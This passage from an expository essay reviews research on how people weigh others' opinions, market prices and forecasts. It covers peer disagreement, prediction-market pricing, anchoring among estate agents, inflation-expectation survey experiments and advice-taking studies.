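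The two main rivals are the extra weight view, on which you may favour your own assessment because it is yours, and the right-reasons view, on which whoever in fact assessed the evidence correctly may keep their original assessment. Neither looks attractive in the horse-race case, because even if you had judged far more races correctly than your friend, comparing answers would give you no evidence of it.

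The main objection to equal weight is that it seems to demand spinelessness. Thoughtful people disagree about almost everything in politics and philosophy, so someone who accepts equal weight might have to give up nearly every conviction. Elga replies that we rarely count opponents on such questions as equals. For example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on the question as she is herself.

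The reply lets people keep their convictions, but it also lets anyone with enough connected opinions discount the people who reject those opinions. A partisan could use Ann's justification to dismiss an economic forecast from the other side, whether or not the partisan's own opinions are any good.

A second objection arises when the view is applied to itself. Suppose you think you should adjust your opinions toward those of trusted advisers, and a trusted adviser thinks you shouldn't. If you follow your view, you must then become less confident that you should follow it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga accepts that views of this kind can give incoherent advice. He proposes adjusting toward others' opinions on many questions, but not on how to handle disagreement.

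Equal weight also differs from averaging two people's numbers, as Elga points out. If two people with the same evidence both say 2%, their agreement gives them no reason to go higher. If their evidence is independent, they may need to raise their answer to 2.67%. They can't determine from the numbers alone which situation they are in.

### Market prices

A market price seems more reasonable to adopt than one person's forecast because many people with money at stake have helped set it. Sanford Grossman gave the classic argument in 1976. In his model, each trader has a private piece of evidence about what an asset will pay. Traders understand how everybody's evidence affects the price, so they can infer the combined evidence from the price. A trader's own evidence then adds nothing to what the price reveals, so every trader is like a respondent with b = 0.

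The argument leads to a paradox. If the price reveals everything, no trader has a reason to gather evidence or act on it, so it is unclear how the evidence got into the price. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey sharpened the problem in 1982 by showing that new private evidence produces no trade if traders start from the same prior, have already made every trade that suits their needs, and all know that the others are rational. Under these conditions, an offer to buy suggests that the buyer knows something good about the asset, so nobody wants to sell. Trading in real markets is heavy, so at least one of the conditions must fail.

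Many models of prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, assume that traders hold different opinions and learn nothing from the price. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, and people commonly read its price as the average probability that traders assign to the event. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that the price can be far from that average.

Suppose traders have equal budgets, care only about expected profit, and bet everything they have. At a price of $0.60, a buyer risks 60 cents per contract and a seller risks 40 cents. Buyers and sellers trade the same number of contracts, so buyers put up 60% of the money. The price is therefore $0.60 whenever 60% of traders think the probability is above 60%, regardless of how far above. If those traders all put the probability at 65% and the rest put it at 10%, the average belief is 43%. With other beliefs, the average can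 be anywhere between 36% and 84% at the same $0.60 price.

The price equals the average belief in the special case where traders have equal budgets and logarithmic utility, which is a particular attitude to risk. Each trader's demand is then proportional to the difference between her belief and the price. The market clears when total demand is zero, which happens only when the price equals the average belief.

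Traders' budgets are far from equal in practice. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every transaction in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, a now-closed betting exchange. One trader placed more than a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney to win. That trader's large standing orders kept prices almost still for several hours on election day while prices on a rival exchange moved sharply. Of the 6,300 accounts, 87% never switched from one candidate to the other. The market still forecast well overall, so its price was informative even though it wasn't a simple average of what people thought.

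Even a price that equals the average belief may be the wrong number to adopt. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs*, Mantovani and Filippin (2026) ran an experiment in which the right answer was quite different from the average belief. They divided 440 participants at the University of Milan-Bicocca into markets of 11 traders. In each round, a computer chose one of four urns containing 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100. Participants traded an asset that paid 100 if most of the marbles in the chosen urn were blue and nothing otherwise.

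Before trading, each trader saw a different number within five of the true count of blue marbles. A trader who saw 45 or less could be certain that blue was in the minority, while one who saw 50 had learned nothing. If the urn held 47 blue marbles, the 11 traders, reasoning correctly, would on average put the probability that most were blue at 28.8%. For the other three urns, the averages would be 40.9%, 59.1% and 71.2%. A trader who knew that the price matched the average could therefore identify the urn. A price of 29 would tell her that it held 47 blue marbles, so she should put the probability that most were blue at zero, not 29%.

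Half the markets used a double auction, in which traders saw offers and trades as they happened. Their closing prices came close to the average belief. The other half used a call auction, in which traders submitted orders without seeing anyone else's and then learned a single price. Call-auction prices stayed nearer to 50. The price was on the wrong side of 50 in 22% of double-auction rounds and 16% of call-auction rounds.

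Participants also reported the probability that most marbles were blue before and after each round, with a cash reward for accuracy. Those who had seen a number from 42 to 45 had conclusive evidence against this, but their average probability rose from about 4% before trading to 13% after the double auction and 16% after the call auction. Across all participants, beliefs became less accurate after trading, and in almost every comparison they moved toward the price.

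Some participants may have had a reason to update, although the shift looks like anchoring on an uninformative price. The starting average was 4% instead of zero, which suggests that a few participants weren't sure they had understood the task. For them, a price near 40 was a reason to doubt themselves. Tired or careless participants might also have drifted toward the middle of the scale the second time they answered. The experiment had no group that reported beliefs twice without trading, so it can't measure how much of the movement came from the price.

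### Estate agents and the asking price

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale's 1987 study of house prices is among the best-known demonstrations of anchoring outside the laboratory. According to Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, dozens of estate agents toured one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. They had twenty minutes to look around and a ten-page packet with the information they would normally use, including recent sales nearby. The packets were identical except for the house's listing price.

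One of the houses had an official appraisal of $135,000, which the agents did not see. Their average estimates for it were:

| Agents' estimate | Listed at $119,900 | Listed at $129,900 | Listed at $139,900 | Listed at $149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 |
| Recommended selling price | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 |
| Reasonable purchase price | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 |
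| Lowest acceptable offer | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 |

Raising the listing price by $30,000 raised the average appraisal by $14,550, or 49 cents for each extra dollar. Most of the increase came between the two lowest listing prices. When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for their three main considerations, only one in ten mentioned the listing price. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an even larger effect, with an anchoring index of 67% among agents. (The index is the difference between two groups' estimates as a share of the difference between the numbers they saw.)

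The listing price carries information because a seller usually knows the house well and has some idea of what buyers will pay. An agent who has spent twenty minutes in the house would be unwise to ignore it, although Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, consider it irrelevant to the appraised value.

An agent might think that listing prices miss a house's value by about as much as her own quick inspection does, and that the two errors are unrelated. By Bayes' rule, she should then give the listing price a weight of one half, which is almost exactly the weight the agents gave it. Their average appraisal was also $5,696 below the lowest listing price and $21,146 below the highest, as one would expect from people who knew that sellers ask for too much.

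Northcraft and Neale chose the listing prices themselves, so the differences between them carried no information about the house. The agents didn't know that, and asking prices in their ordinary work are presumably not arbitrary. To show that agents overreacted by raising their estimates 49 cents for each extra dollar of listing price, a researcher would need to know how well listing prices predict values and how well agents can judge a house without them.

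Chapman and Johnson describe the standard solution, which is to use a number that people know is uninformative, such as the result of a wheel spin. In their opening example, respondents added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, considered whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after that year, and then estimated the year of his defeat. Their estimates rose with the computed year. The agents in Tucson had no comparable reason to ignore the listing price.

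The agents can still be faulted, because an appraisal is supposed to be independent, and one influenced by the asking price gives the client less independent information than the client paid for. An appraiser who does this fails to do the job as intended, but isn't necessarily wrong about what the house is worth. The agents' silence about the listing price is also suspicious. They may not have noticed its influence, or, as Plous suggests, some may have been reluctant to admit it. In either case, people can use information sensibly without reporting that they used it.

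### Asking for an estimate before showing the price

One possible remedy is to make people commit to a view before they see the number. Olson, Twardy and colleagues (2014), in *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market*, tried this on DAGGRE, an online market for forecasting events of interest to American intelligence agencies. Participants could change the market's probability for an event by entering their own.

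Olson and colleagues assigned about 1,275 people to each of two groups. One group saw the current market probability straight away. The other had to give their highest, lowest and best estimates of the probability before they could see the market and edit it. The researchers expected people who had made their own estimates to use them as a reference point and be less drawn to the market's figure.

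People in the estimate-first group moved from their best estimates toward the market when they made their edits, and their first edits did not differ significantly from the other group's. The accuracy of first edits did not differ significantly either. The average Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, was 0.60 in the estimate-first group (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75) and 0.71 in the other (0.60 to 0.82). Olson and colleagues concluded that the market's influence was not a bias, since it did not make forecasts less accurate and might have improved them.

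The results are weak evidence for that conclusion. Of the 412 people who gave estimates on questions with a known outcome, only 80 went on to edit the market, compared with 145 active editors in the other group. With groups this small, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, and the 80 who continued may have been unusual. More importantly, everyone saw the market's probability before editing it. If it influenced both groups equally, their edits would look alike. The comparison tests whether committing to an estimate weakens that influence, but it can't show that there was none.

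Greater accuracy doesn't show that the response was rational either, because moving too far toward a good number can still be better than ignoring it. Suppose our respondent's own expectation and a forecast each have an error variance of 4, and the errors are independent. If she ignores the forecast, her expected squared error is 4. If she gives it the optimal weight of 0.5, the error falls to 2. If anchoring raises the weight to 0.7, the error is 0.3² × 4 + 0.7² × 4 = 2.32, which is above the minimum but still well below 4. If she copies the forecast outright, the error is 4, the same as if she had ignored it.

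## How much weight people give the number, and what changes it

In published survey experiments, people have closed anywhere from 8% to 88% of the gap between what they believed and the number they saw. Any figure in this range can be consistent with Bayes' rule, because the right weight depends on how sure people were and how good they thought the source was. But the rule also predicts who should move furthest, which researchers can test.

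### The learning-rate regression

People change their answers between two questions for all sorts of reasons, so the researcher has to isolate the change that the signal caused. For experiments with a passive control group, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, give the usual regression:

change = β₀ + β₁ × treatment × gap + β₂ × treatment + β₃ × gap + error

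The change is a person's posterior expectation minus their prior one. Treatment is 1 for people who saw the signal and 0 for the control group. The gap is the perception gap, which the researcher also calculates for the control group, using the signal that group would have seen.

The learning rate is β₁, the extra share of the gap that people close because they saw the signal. β₂ measures any effect of the signal that doesn't depend on the gap. β₃ is the share of the gap that people in the control group close without seeing the signal.

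The control group moves toward the forecast without having seen it because some people think harder when they hear the question a second time, and others correct a typing error. Someone who means 6% but types 60% starts 58 points above a forecast of 2%. When she corrects her answer, she closes 54 of those 58 points. In the treatment group, she would seem to have put a lot of weight on the forecast. Typing errors should be equally common in both groups, so the control group shows how much of the movement they explain.

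If everyone in the treatment group adopted the signal as their expectation, each person's change would equal their gap, and a graph of changes against gaps would have a slope of 1. β₁ would also be 1 if the control group's expectations didn't change. If the control group closed 10% of its gap, β₁ would be 0.9.

Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, avoid this problem by regressing new answers on old ones and measuring how much flatter the line is in the treatment group than in the control group. If each extra point in the old answer adds 0.9 points to the new one in the control group and 0.4 points in the treatment group, the line is flatter by 0.5/0.9, or 56%. If everyone in the treatment group fully adopts the number they are shown, that group's line is flat and the measure is exactly 100%, however much the control group's answers change.

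The slope can be 1 even if nobody adopted the signal. If everybody answered with the signal plus one point, for example, the slope would be 1 and the extra point would appear in β₂.

The slope can also exceed every individual's learning rate. Suppose half the treatment group has a gap of −1 point and closes 40% of it, while the other half is less sure, has a gap of −8 points and closes 80% of it. Their answers change by −0.4 and −6.4 points. The changes differ by 6 points and the gaps by 7, so the estimated learning rate is 6/7, or about 0.86, even though nobody in the sample closed more than 80% of their gap.

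### Why the rates differ so much

Haaland and colleagues collected learning rates from experiments on a range of subjects. These are some of the immediate rates, which researchers measured in the same survey that showed people the number:

| Belief | Number shown | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs in a city | Official statistics | 0.88 |
| Own earnings rank in a city | Official statistics, tailored to the person's income | 0.87 |
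| Government debt relative to GDP | The actual figure | 0.62 |
| Inflation | Average professional forecast | 0.39 |
| Chance of a recession | One professional's forecast | 0.32 |
| Growth in house prices | Past growth in house prices | 0.18 |
| Own earnings after a given college degree | Average earnings after that degree | 0.08 |

The two highest rates come from Bottan and Perez-Truglia. A rate near 0.9 is roughly what Bayes' rule would suggest here, even though these rates look like the clearest case of people repeating what they have just read. The statistics people saw were close to the answer they were asked for, and few people know much about living costs in another city that a statistical agency doesn't.

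At the other end of the table, Wiswall and Zafar told students what graduates earn on average and asked what they expected to earn themselves. Students know a good deal about their own grades and plans that the average doesn't reflect. But Wiswall and Zafar found a rate of 0.34 in a second study of the same question, so the subject matter can't fully explain the differences in rates.

The house-price learning rate in Armona, Fuster and Zafar is low partly because of how researchers define it. People learned about past growth and then forecast future growth. Suppose a homeowner thought local prices had risen by 1% and learns that they rose by 5%. If she believes the figure but thinks only a quarter of past growth carries over into the next year, she raises her forecast by one point. The gap between her original estimate and the figure was four points, so her learning rate is 0.25, even though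 she fully believes the figure for past growth.

The updating rates for inflation (Armantier and colleagues) and recession (Roth and Wohlfart) come from showing people professional forecasts of the same outcome they were asked about. Respondents gave the forecasts roughly a third of the weight and their own prior expectations about two thirds. If they anchored on the forecasts, the anchoring was far from complete.

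### Inflation in the United States and Argentina

Cavallo and colleagues ran their experiment in the United States, where prices had risen by an average of 1.8% a year over the previous five years, and in Argentina, where the average was about 22.5%. People in Argentina had more to lose by ignoring inflation, and newspapers there often put it on the front page. If people gather information when it is worth the trouble, Argentines should have had firmer beliefs about inflation and given less weight to anything an interviewer showed them.

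The American experiment had four treatment groups of about 800 people each. One group saw the official statistics, one saw a table of supermarket prices, one saw both, and one saw the price of an invented product. Each table listed six products, one from each of six categories such as bread, cereal and shampoo, with their real prices on the same date in two successive years and the average change. An algorithm chose the products so that the average change was a whole number between −2% and 7%, but respondents read that the products came at random from a database of hundreds.

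In Argentina, Cavallo and colleagues surveyed 691 college graduates and, separately, 3,653 members of an opinion-poll panel. Some graduates saw an inflation figure of 24%, taken from private estimates because the official statistics had lost credibility. Others saw product tables averaging 19%, 24% or 29%. The panel members in the treatment groups all saw product tables, with averages from 16% to 34%.

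To avoid the problem in the house-price example, Cavallo and colleagues used the calculation illustrated earlier with invented figures. It rests on this regression:

expected future inflation = γ₀ + γ₁ × perceived past inflation + γ₂ × gap

They set the gap between the statistics and people's beliefs to zero for the control group. γ₁ is the pass-through, or how much each extra point of perceived past inflation adds to expected inflation. γ₂ is how much each point of the gap moves expectations. It equals the pass-through multiplied by the weight on the signal, so the weight is γ₂/γ₁. For the Americans, γ₁ was 0.757 and γ₂ was about 0.63, so the weight on the statistics was about 0.84.

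This division assumes the pass-through is causal. But people's initial beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who think past inflation was high may also be gloomy about the future for other reasons. If so, the true pass-through is smaller than 0.757 and the weight on the signal is larger than 0.84.

Americans gave the product tables a weight of 0.69. The Argentine graduates gave 0.43 to the inflation figure and 0.46 to the product tables, and the panel members gave 0.49 to the product tables. Cavallo and colleagues summarise this as a weight on prior beliefs of about 15% in the United States and 50% in Argentina. The American figure matches only the respondents who saw inflation statistics, because those who saw product tables gave their prior beliefs a weight of 31%.

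Argentines gave less weight to both the inflation figure and supermarket prices. Distrust after years of official manipulation might explain why they gave less weight to the inflation figure, but it is a less likely explanation for supermarket prices, which are easier to trust. Cavallo and colleagues also found that learning rates differed much less by education, sex or age than between the countries.

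A constant anchoring weight also fits these results. If τ were 0.3 in both countries, the American weight of 0.84 on the statistics would imply a Bayesian weight r of 0.77, and the Argentine weight of 0.43 would imply an r of 0.19. Argentines would still be better informed, but people in both countries would be anchored. The comparison is good evidence that people learn from the numbers, but it doesn't show whether they also anchor on them.

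### Six products against a national index

The Americans who saw both the statistics and a table of six products should have relied mostly on the statistics, which summarise thousands of prices. Cavallo and colleagues say in their introduction that people weighted the two equally, but they estimate a weight of 0.45 for the table and 0.28 for the statistics.

We can work out what a Bayesian would have done from the groups that saw only one signal. A weight of 0.84 on the statistics means that people treated them as about 5.2 times as informative as their own beliefs (0.838/0.162). By the same calculation, they treated the product table as about 2.2 times as informative. If the errors in the two sources are independent, a person who sees both should divide her weight in the proportions 5.2 to 2.2 to 1:

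| | Statistics | Product table | Own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian prediction | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| Actual weights | 28% | 45% | 27% |

Respondents saw the product table last, so they may have given it so much weight because it was the most recent number. But recency can't explain why they gave their own prior beliefs 27% of the weight, when people who saw only the statistics gave theirs 16%. Having more information should have made them rely less on their prior beliefs. Perhaps seeing two sources disagree made people trust both less.

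Cavallo and colleagues suggest several reasons why people give weight to the products. People often don't realize that a large sample is more reliable than a small one. They may also find the price of bread easier to recall and relate to than an index, or may distrust official statistics, even in the United States.

A further experiment in Buenos Aires indicates that people use such price information even without being prompted by a table. Interviewers stopped 1,140 shoppers as they left a supermarket, scanned their receipts, and asked them to recall what some of their purchases had cost a year earlier. The shoppers remembered poorly, and the price increase they recalled was only 0.13 percentage points larger for each extra point of actual increase.

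The interviewers picked the products at random, so some shoppers had to think about items whose prices they remembered as rising steeply. These shoppers expected 37.4% inflation, compared with 32.8% for those who remembered smaller increases. The products' actual price changes made almost no difference. Nobody had shown these shoppers an inflation figure to copy, but the prices they had just recalled may have influenced their answers much as a figure would have.

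### Do people move further when they are less sure?

When people whose beliefs were further from the signal change their answers more, this is weak evidence of genuine learning, because someone with a constant anchoring weight also moves further when her belief starts further from the signal. Researchers often take this pattern as a sign of learning, and Haaland and colleagues cite Armantier and colleagues' inflation experiment among the studies that examine it.

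A more informative comparison is between people who are equally far from the signal but differ in how sure they are. Cavallo and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were in their beliefs about past inflation. Among Americans who saw product tables, the less confident gave the table a weight of 0.75 and the more confident gave it 0.58. In Argentina, the weights were 0.62 and 0.41. Both differences are statistically significant and in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts.

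Anchoring is also consistent with this, but it requires a larger difference in uncertainty between the groups. With no anchoring, the American weights imply that the less confident group's prior variance was about 2.2 times the other group's. If τ were 0.3 for everyone, the ratio would have to be 2.7. Measuring people's uncertainty directly, by asking for probabilities, could in principle distinguish anchoring from no anchoring, but a self-rating from "very unsure" to "very sure" is too crude.

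Cavallo and colleagues also asked how confident people were in their final answers. The statistics raised confidence by about a third of a standard deviation, and the product tables raised it by somewhat less. For a Bayesian with normally distributed beliefs, the gain in confidence should not depend on how high or low the number is. In the Argentine panel it didn't, even though the figures in the tables ranged from 16% to 34%.

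This result is slight evidence against the anchored updating rule as a description of what people believe, because under that rule a number far from a person's prior leaves her more torn between the two. In the United States, however, tables showing falling or flat prices affected confidence differently from tables showing rising prices. Cavallo and colleagues take this as a hint that people are less willing to accept price decreases. The anchored rule could also explain a smaller gain in confidence from a table showing −2%, because that number was far from the average belief of about 5%.

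Even if confident people revise their estimates less, they may not be following Bayes' rule. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) created a situation where one kind of confidence should not affect how much people revise. They showed 118 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, a grid of 100 black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. A computer then picked a square at random, and participants gave the probability that it was white. They then saw the result of a test that identified the colour correctly 60% of the time for some participants and 80% for others, and gave the probability again.

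People who glimpse the grid are unsure how many squares are white, but the chance they give a single square of being white should depend only on the average of the numbers they each consider, weighted by how likely they think each number is. Suppose one participant has counted 40 white squares, and another thinks that 30 and 50 are equally likely. Both should say the square has a 40% chance of being white. If an 80% accurate test of that square then comes back "white", both should say 73%.

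Participants in the experiment updated less than Bayes' rule requires in both conditions, but the shortfall was 3.8 percentage points larger in the long-viewing condition, when they had time to count. The exponent on the prior in Grether's rule rose from 0.76 to 0.88, and the exponent on the signal fell from 0.35 to 0.24. About a third of participants never changed their answers in that condition.

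Participants also changed their estimates by about the same amount, on average, wherever they started, although their initial confidence should have affected the size of the change. An 80% accurate test should move someone who starts at 50% by 30 points, whichever colour it indicates. Someone who starts at 90% should move up by 7 points or down by 21, depending on the colour.

Everyone did the short-viewing tasks first, so boredom may explain some of their later reluctance to change their beliefs. The participants were also judging between two possible outcomes, and nobody suggested an answer they could copy. Still, the experiment suggests that people may have a general habit of changing their beliefs less when they feel sure, whether or not Bayes' rule calls for it. That habit could partly explain the difference between confident and unconfident respondents in the inflation surveys.

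### Does a better source get more weight?

Several experiments described by Haaland and colleagues found that how much people update depends on the source of the information. Korlyakova gave people information about ethnic discrimination from either experts or ordinary people, and they updated more when it came from experts. Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey drew some people's attention to the government's inconsistency during the coronavirus pandemic, which made them less inclined to revise their beliefs about the number of deaths. In other work, Cavallo and colleagues found that households allow for what they see as bias in official statistics.

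A constant pull toward whatever number people see could not produce these differences, though it could exist alongside them. If the pull, τ, is equally strong for experts and ordinary people, the difference between them has to come from learning. Anchoring would only shrink that difference, because it leaves less of the gap between people's prior expectations and the number for learning to close.

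According to Cavallo and colleagues, Armantier and colleagues found that information about food prices changed people's expectations for the prices of the things they buy themselves more than it changed their expectations for inflation in general. If the number had merely stuck in people's minds, it should have affected both answers about equally, so these respondents seem to have considered what the information was about.

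It is less clear whether people respond to quality by the right amount. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested this with 500 participants and signals of 16 strengths. Participants started with two equally likely possibilities, then received one signal that pointed to the right one with a known probability. The Bayesian answer is that probability, so after a 70% accurate signal, they should think the possibility it points to is 70% likely.

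When the accuracy was two thirds or more, participants moved too little. Below 60%, they moved too far, and they treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. Augenblick and colleagues summarise the pattern with a formula in which strength is the natural logarithm of the odds:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

By this formula, people treat an 80% accurate signal as if it were about 76% accurate, and a 51% accurate signal as if it were about 52%. They judge a signal's strength correctly when its accuracy is about 64%. Earlier experiments mostly used stronger signals, which would explain why most of them found that people adjust their beliefs too little. Augenblick and colleagues attribute the errors to people's imprecise sense of how informative a signal is, which pulls their estimates of its strength toward the middle. Participants who did worse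 on a test of reflective thinking made larger errors in both directions.

Augenblick and colleagues looked for the same pattern in markets, where the stakes are higher. A Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, as much as her uncertainty falls, with movement measured as the sum of the squared changes in her beliefs. In betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news carried little information. They tended to move too little close to the outcome, when news was more informative.

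If people misjudge sources in surveys in the same way, they will give a poor source too much weight and a good one too little. That would fit the American inflation experiment, where people gave six supermarket products a weight of 0.69 and the national statistics only a little more. Giving a poor source too much weight would also look like anchoring, since people would move their expectations further than the information justified.

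Anchoring on the signal never makes people move too little, so it can't explain the other half of the pattern. A person who is also pulled toward her old belief could show both halves, like the respondent in the earlier example whose weight on the signal was 0.2 + 0.6r. The two explanations differ when the signal is completely worthless. Its strength is then zero, so it has no effect in Augenblick and colleagues' formula, but an anchored respondent still moves.

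### When people already know the number

A forecast or statistic should have no effect on someone who has already taken it into account. Weber and colleagues tested this by repeating similar experiments in several countries as inflation rose after 2020. Comparing a country with itself at different times avoids many of the difficulties of comparing the United States with Argentina.

Their largest survey covered American households, usually 15,000 to 20,000 at a time. Respondents first gave probabilities for different ranges of inflation over the next year, from which the researchers calculated a prior expectation. Treatment groups then saw the latest inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's inflation target or its inflation forecast. Finally, everyone gave a single figure for expected inflation.

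In 2018, with inflation close to 2%, each extra point in the prior expectation added 0.85 points to the final answer in the control group and only about 0.2 in the treatment groups. By Weber and colleagues' measure, people in the treatment groups gave the number they were shown about three quarters of the weight. By late 2021, with inflation far higher, the weight on the latest inflation rate had fallen to about a quarter. The weight on the Federal Reserve's target fell less, presumably because the news covered rising prices more than monetary policy.

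Firms in New Zealand, where inflation stayed below 2.5% throughout the study, gave the numbers weights between about 0.35 and 0.95 in four experiments from 2014 to 2019. American firms gave the latest inflation rate a weight of 0.73 in 2019 and 0.52 in 2023, but the difference could be due to chance because each survey had only about 300 firms. Firms in Uruguay, where inflation averaged about 8%, showed no response. However, Weber and colleagues measured their answers in the following month's survey, so an immediate effect could have faded by then.

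Weber and colleagues consider four reasons why the weights fell. People might have become surer of their own expectations, but surveys show their uncertainty stayed flat or rose slightly. They might have lost trust in official sources, but trust in the head of the Federal Reserve was about the same in 2023 as in 2014. They might have come to see inflation as more persistent, which would give them more reason to follow current inflation. That would explain a weaker response to the latest inflation rate but not a weaker response to forecasts, and both responses weakened.

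The remaining explanation is that more people already knew the numbers. Internet searches about inflation and media coverage of it both increased, and the average household's idea of current inflation became much more accurate. If a share s of people already know the number and the rest give it a weight of r, the average weight is:

average weight = (1 − s) × r

If r is 0.8, a fall in the average weight from 0.75 to 0.25 would mean that the informed share rose from 6% to 69%. The evidence for such a rise is indirect, since searches and news coverage don't show what any particular respondent knew, but this explanation fits the data better than the alternatives.

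Weber and colleagues made a more direct comparison using a survey of euro-area households in late 2022. They divided respondents by how much attention they said they paid to inflation. Those who paid a lot of attention gave the number a weight of about zero, while the others gave it 0.19. The difference was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06). The attentive households probably ignored the number because they already knew it. Greater confidence in their own forecasts doesn't explain the difference, since the two groups were about equally uncertain about future inflation.

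### How large could a constant pull be?

A fixed pull toward the number can't explain why the weights fell as inflation rose, because the surveys showed people numbers in much the same way each time. It could still have been present throughout. With anchoring, the average weight becomes:

average weight = τ + (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × r

If everyone anchors on the number with the same weight, τ, then the total weight they give it can't fall below τ, even if they all already knew the number. The lowest weights that researchers have measured are therefore upper limits on τ. The limit is about 0.25 in the data on American households in late 2021, and about 0.15 for attentive households in the euro area, using the top of the 95% confidence interval. It is lower still for Wiswall and Zafar's students, whose learning rate was 0.08. Adding a pull toward people's old beliefs doesn't raise these limits,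 because that pull reduces the weight on learning and leaves τ as the minimum.

If τ were 0.08 everywhere, anchoring would matter little in most of these experiments. Armantier and colleagues' learning rate of 0.39 would imply a Bayesian weight of 0.34, so nearly all of the movement in expectations would be learning.

But τ may be smaller for people who are sure of their answer. People with only a vague idea would then be easier to sway and would also have more to learn, so anchoring and learning would both be strongest in the same people. The inattentive euro-area households might have closed 19% of the gap because they were hearing the inflation rate for the first time, or because they had no firm view and were drawn toward the number they were shown.

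## How many people answer with exactly the number they were given

A learning rate is an average, and very different samples can produce the same one. Take ten respondents who all expect 6% inflation and then hear a forecast of 2%. In each of these invented samples, they close 40% of the gap on average:

| Sample | The ten answers | Average | Median | Answers of exactly 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
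| Everyone compromises | Ten say 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0 |
| People adopt or ignore | Four say 2%, six say 6% | 4.4% | 6% | 4 |
| Some of each | Two say 2%, five say 4.4%, three say 6% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 2 |

In the second sample, the average does not match anyone's answer, so researchers have to look at the individual answers to find out how many people repeated the forecast.

The average weight still limits how many people can have adopted the forecast exactly. If nobody moves away from the forecast or beyond it, each person's weight lies between 0 and 1. Adopters have a weight of 1, so an average of 0.4 means that at most 40% of people adopted the forecast. This limit is of little use when the average is high. An average of 0.84, like the weight Americans gave to official inflation statistics, could come from a sample with 84% adopters or from one with none.

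### Choosing and averaging in advice studies

Psychologists who study advice have long looked at individual answers. In their usual experiment, the judge-advisor system, a participant estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise. They measure the response with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

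*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of someone who first says 150, sees advice of 163, and settles on 155. She has moved 5 of the 13 units, so the weight on the advice is 0.38. This weight is the learning rate for a single person, but without a control group to remove the effect of typing errors and second thoughts.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight people gave to advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. People therefore give more weight to advisers who sound better, as they do in the survey experiments. They also give substantial weight to advisers who sound unreliable. This could be partly because the number itself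 influences them, although poor advice can still be worth something.

Psychologists have usually taken averages below one half as a sign of "egocentric discounting", or giving too much weight to one's own opinion. In 2009 Jack Soll and Richard Larrick pointed out that the individual weights typically form three peaks, at 0, at 1 and in between, which the averages hide. Some people choose between their own estimate and the adviser's, while others average the two.

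Choosing one estimate instead of averaging the two can be reasonable. Suppose a participant's own estimates have an error variance of 9, the adviser's have an error variance of 1, and the errors are independent. A simple average has an expected squared error of 2.5, while adopting the advice gives an error of 1. The best possible weight on the advice is 0.9, which reduces the error only slightly more, to 0.9. Choosing works badly when the two estimates are about equally good, or when the participant can't tell whose is better.

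Himmelstein's model separates the two kinds of response. In the first stage, a person declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise. Only those who compromise reach the second stage, where they settle on a weight between 0 and 1. The average is then:

average weight = share who adopt + share who compromise × average weight among compromisers

For the third invented sample, this is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. In the model, the three shares and the compromisers' weights can also depend on circumstances such as the adviser's competence or the distance between the advice and the first estimate, so researchers can use it to tell whether a change in the average comes from more people copying or from compromisers moving further toward the advice.

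Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to existing experiments. In one, Schultze and colleagues asked people to estimate the distances between European capitals and found that they gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. The low weight on close advice came mostly from people declining it, since they had little reason to change an answer that the adviser had more or less confirmed. In another, by Logg and colleagues, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. According to the model, this happened because more people adopted the algorithm's advice outright, while those who compromised did not give it more weight.

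In a much larger analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people fully adopted the advice relatively rarely. The studies differed a great deal, though, and in some, more people declined the advice than compromised.

A constant τ would move everyone at least part of the way toward the number they were given, so people who don't move at all count against the idea that everyone feels the same pull. If there are many such people, either they feel no pull or something else cancels it, such as attachment to their first answer.

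Some evidence suggests that people are attached to their own estimates. In an experiment described in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining other people's estimates. They had received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments in both tasks. Two leading explanations are that people know the reasons for their own opinions and that they think they are better than others. Neither adequately explained why participants gave their own estimates too much weight.

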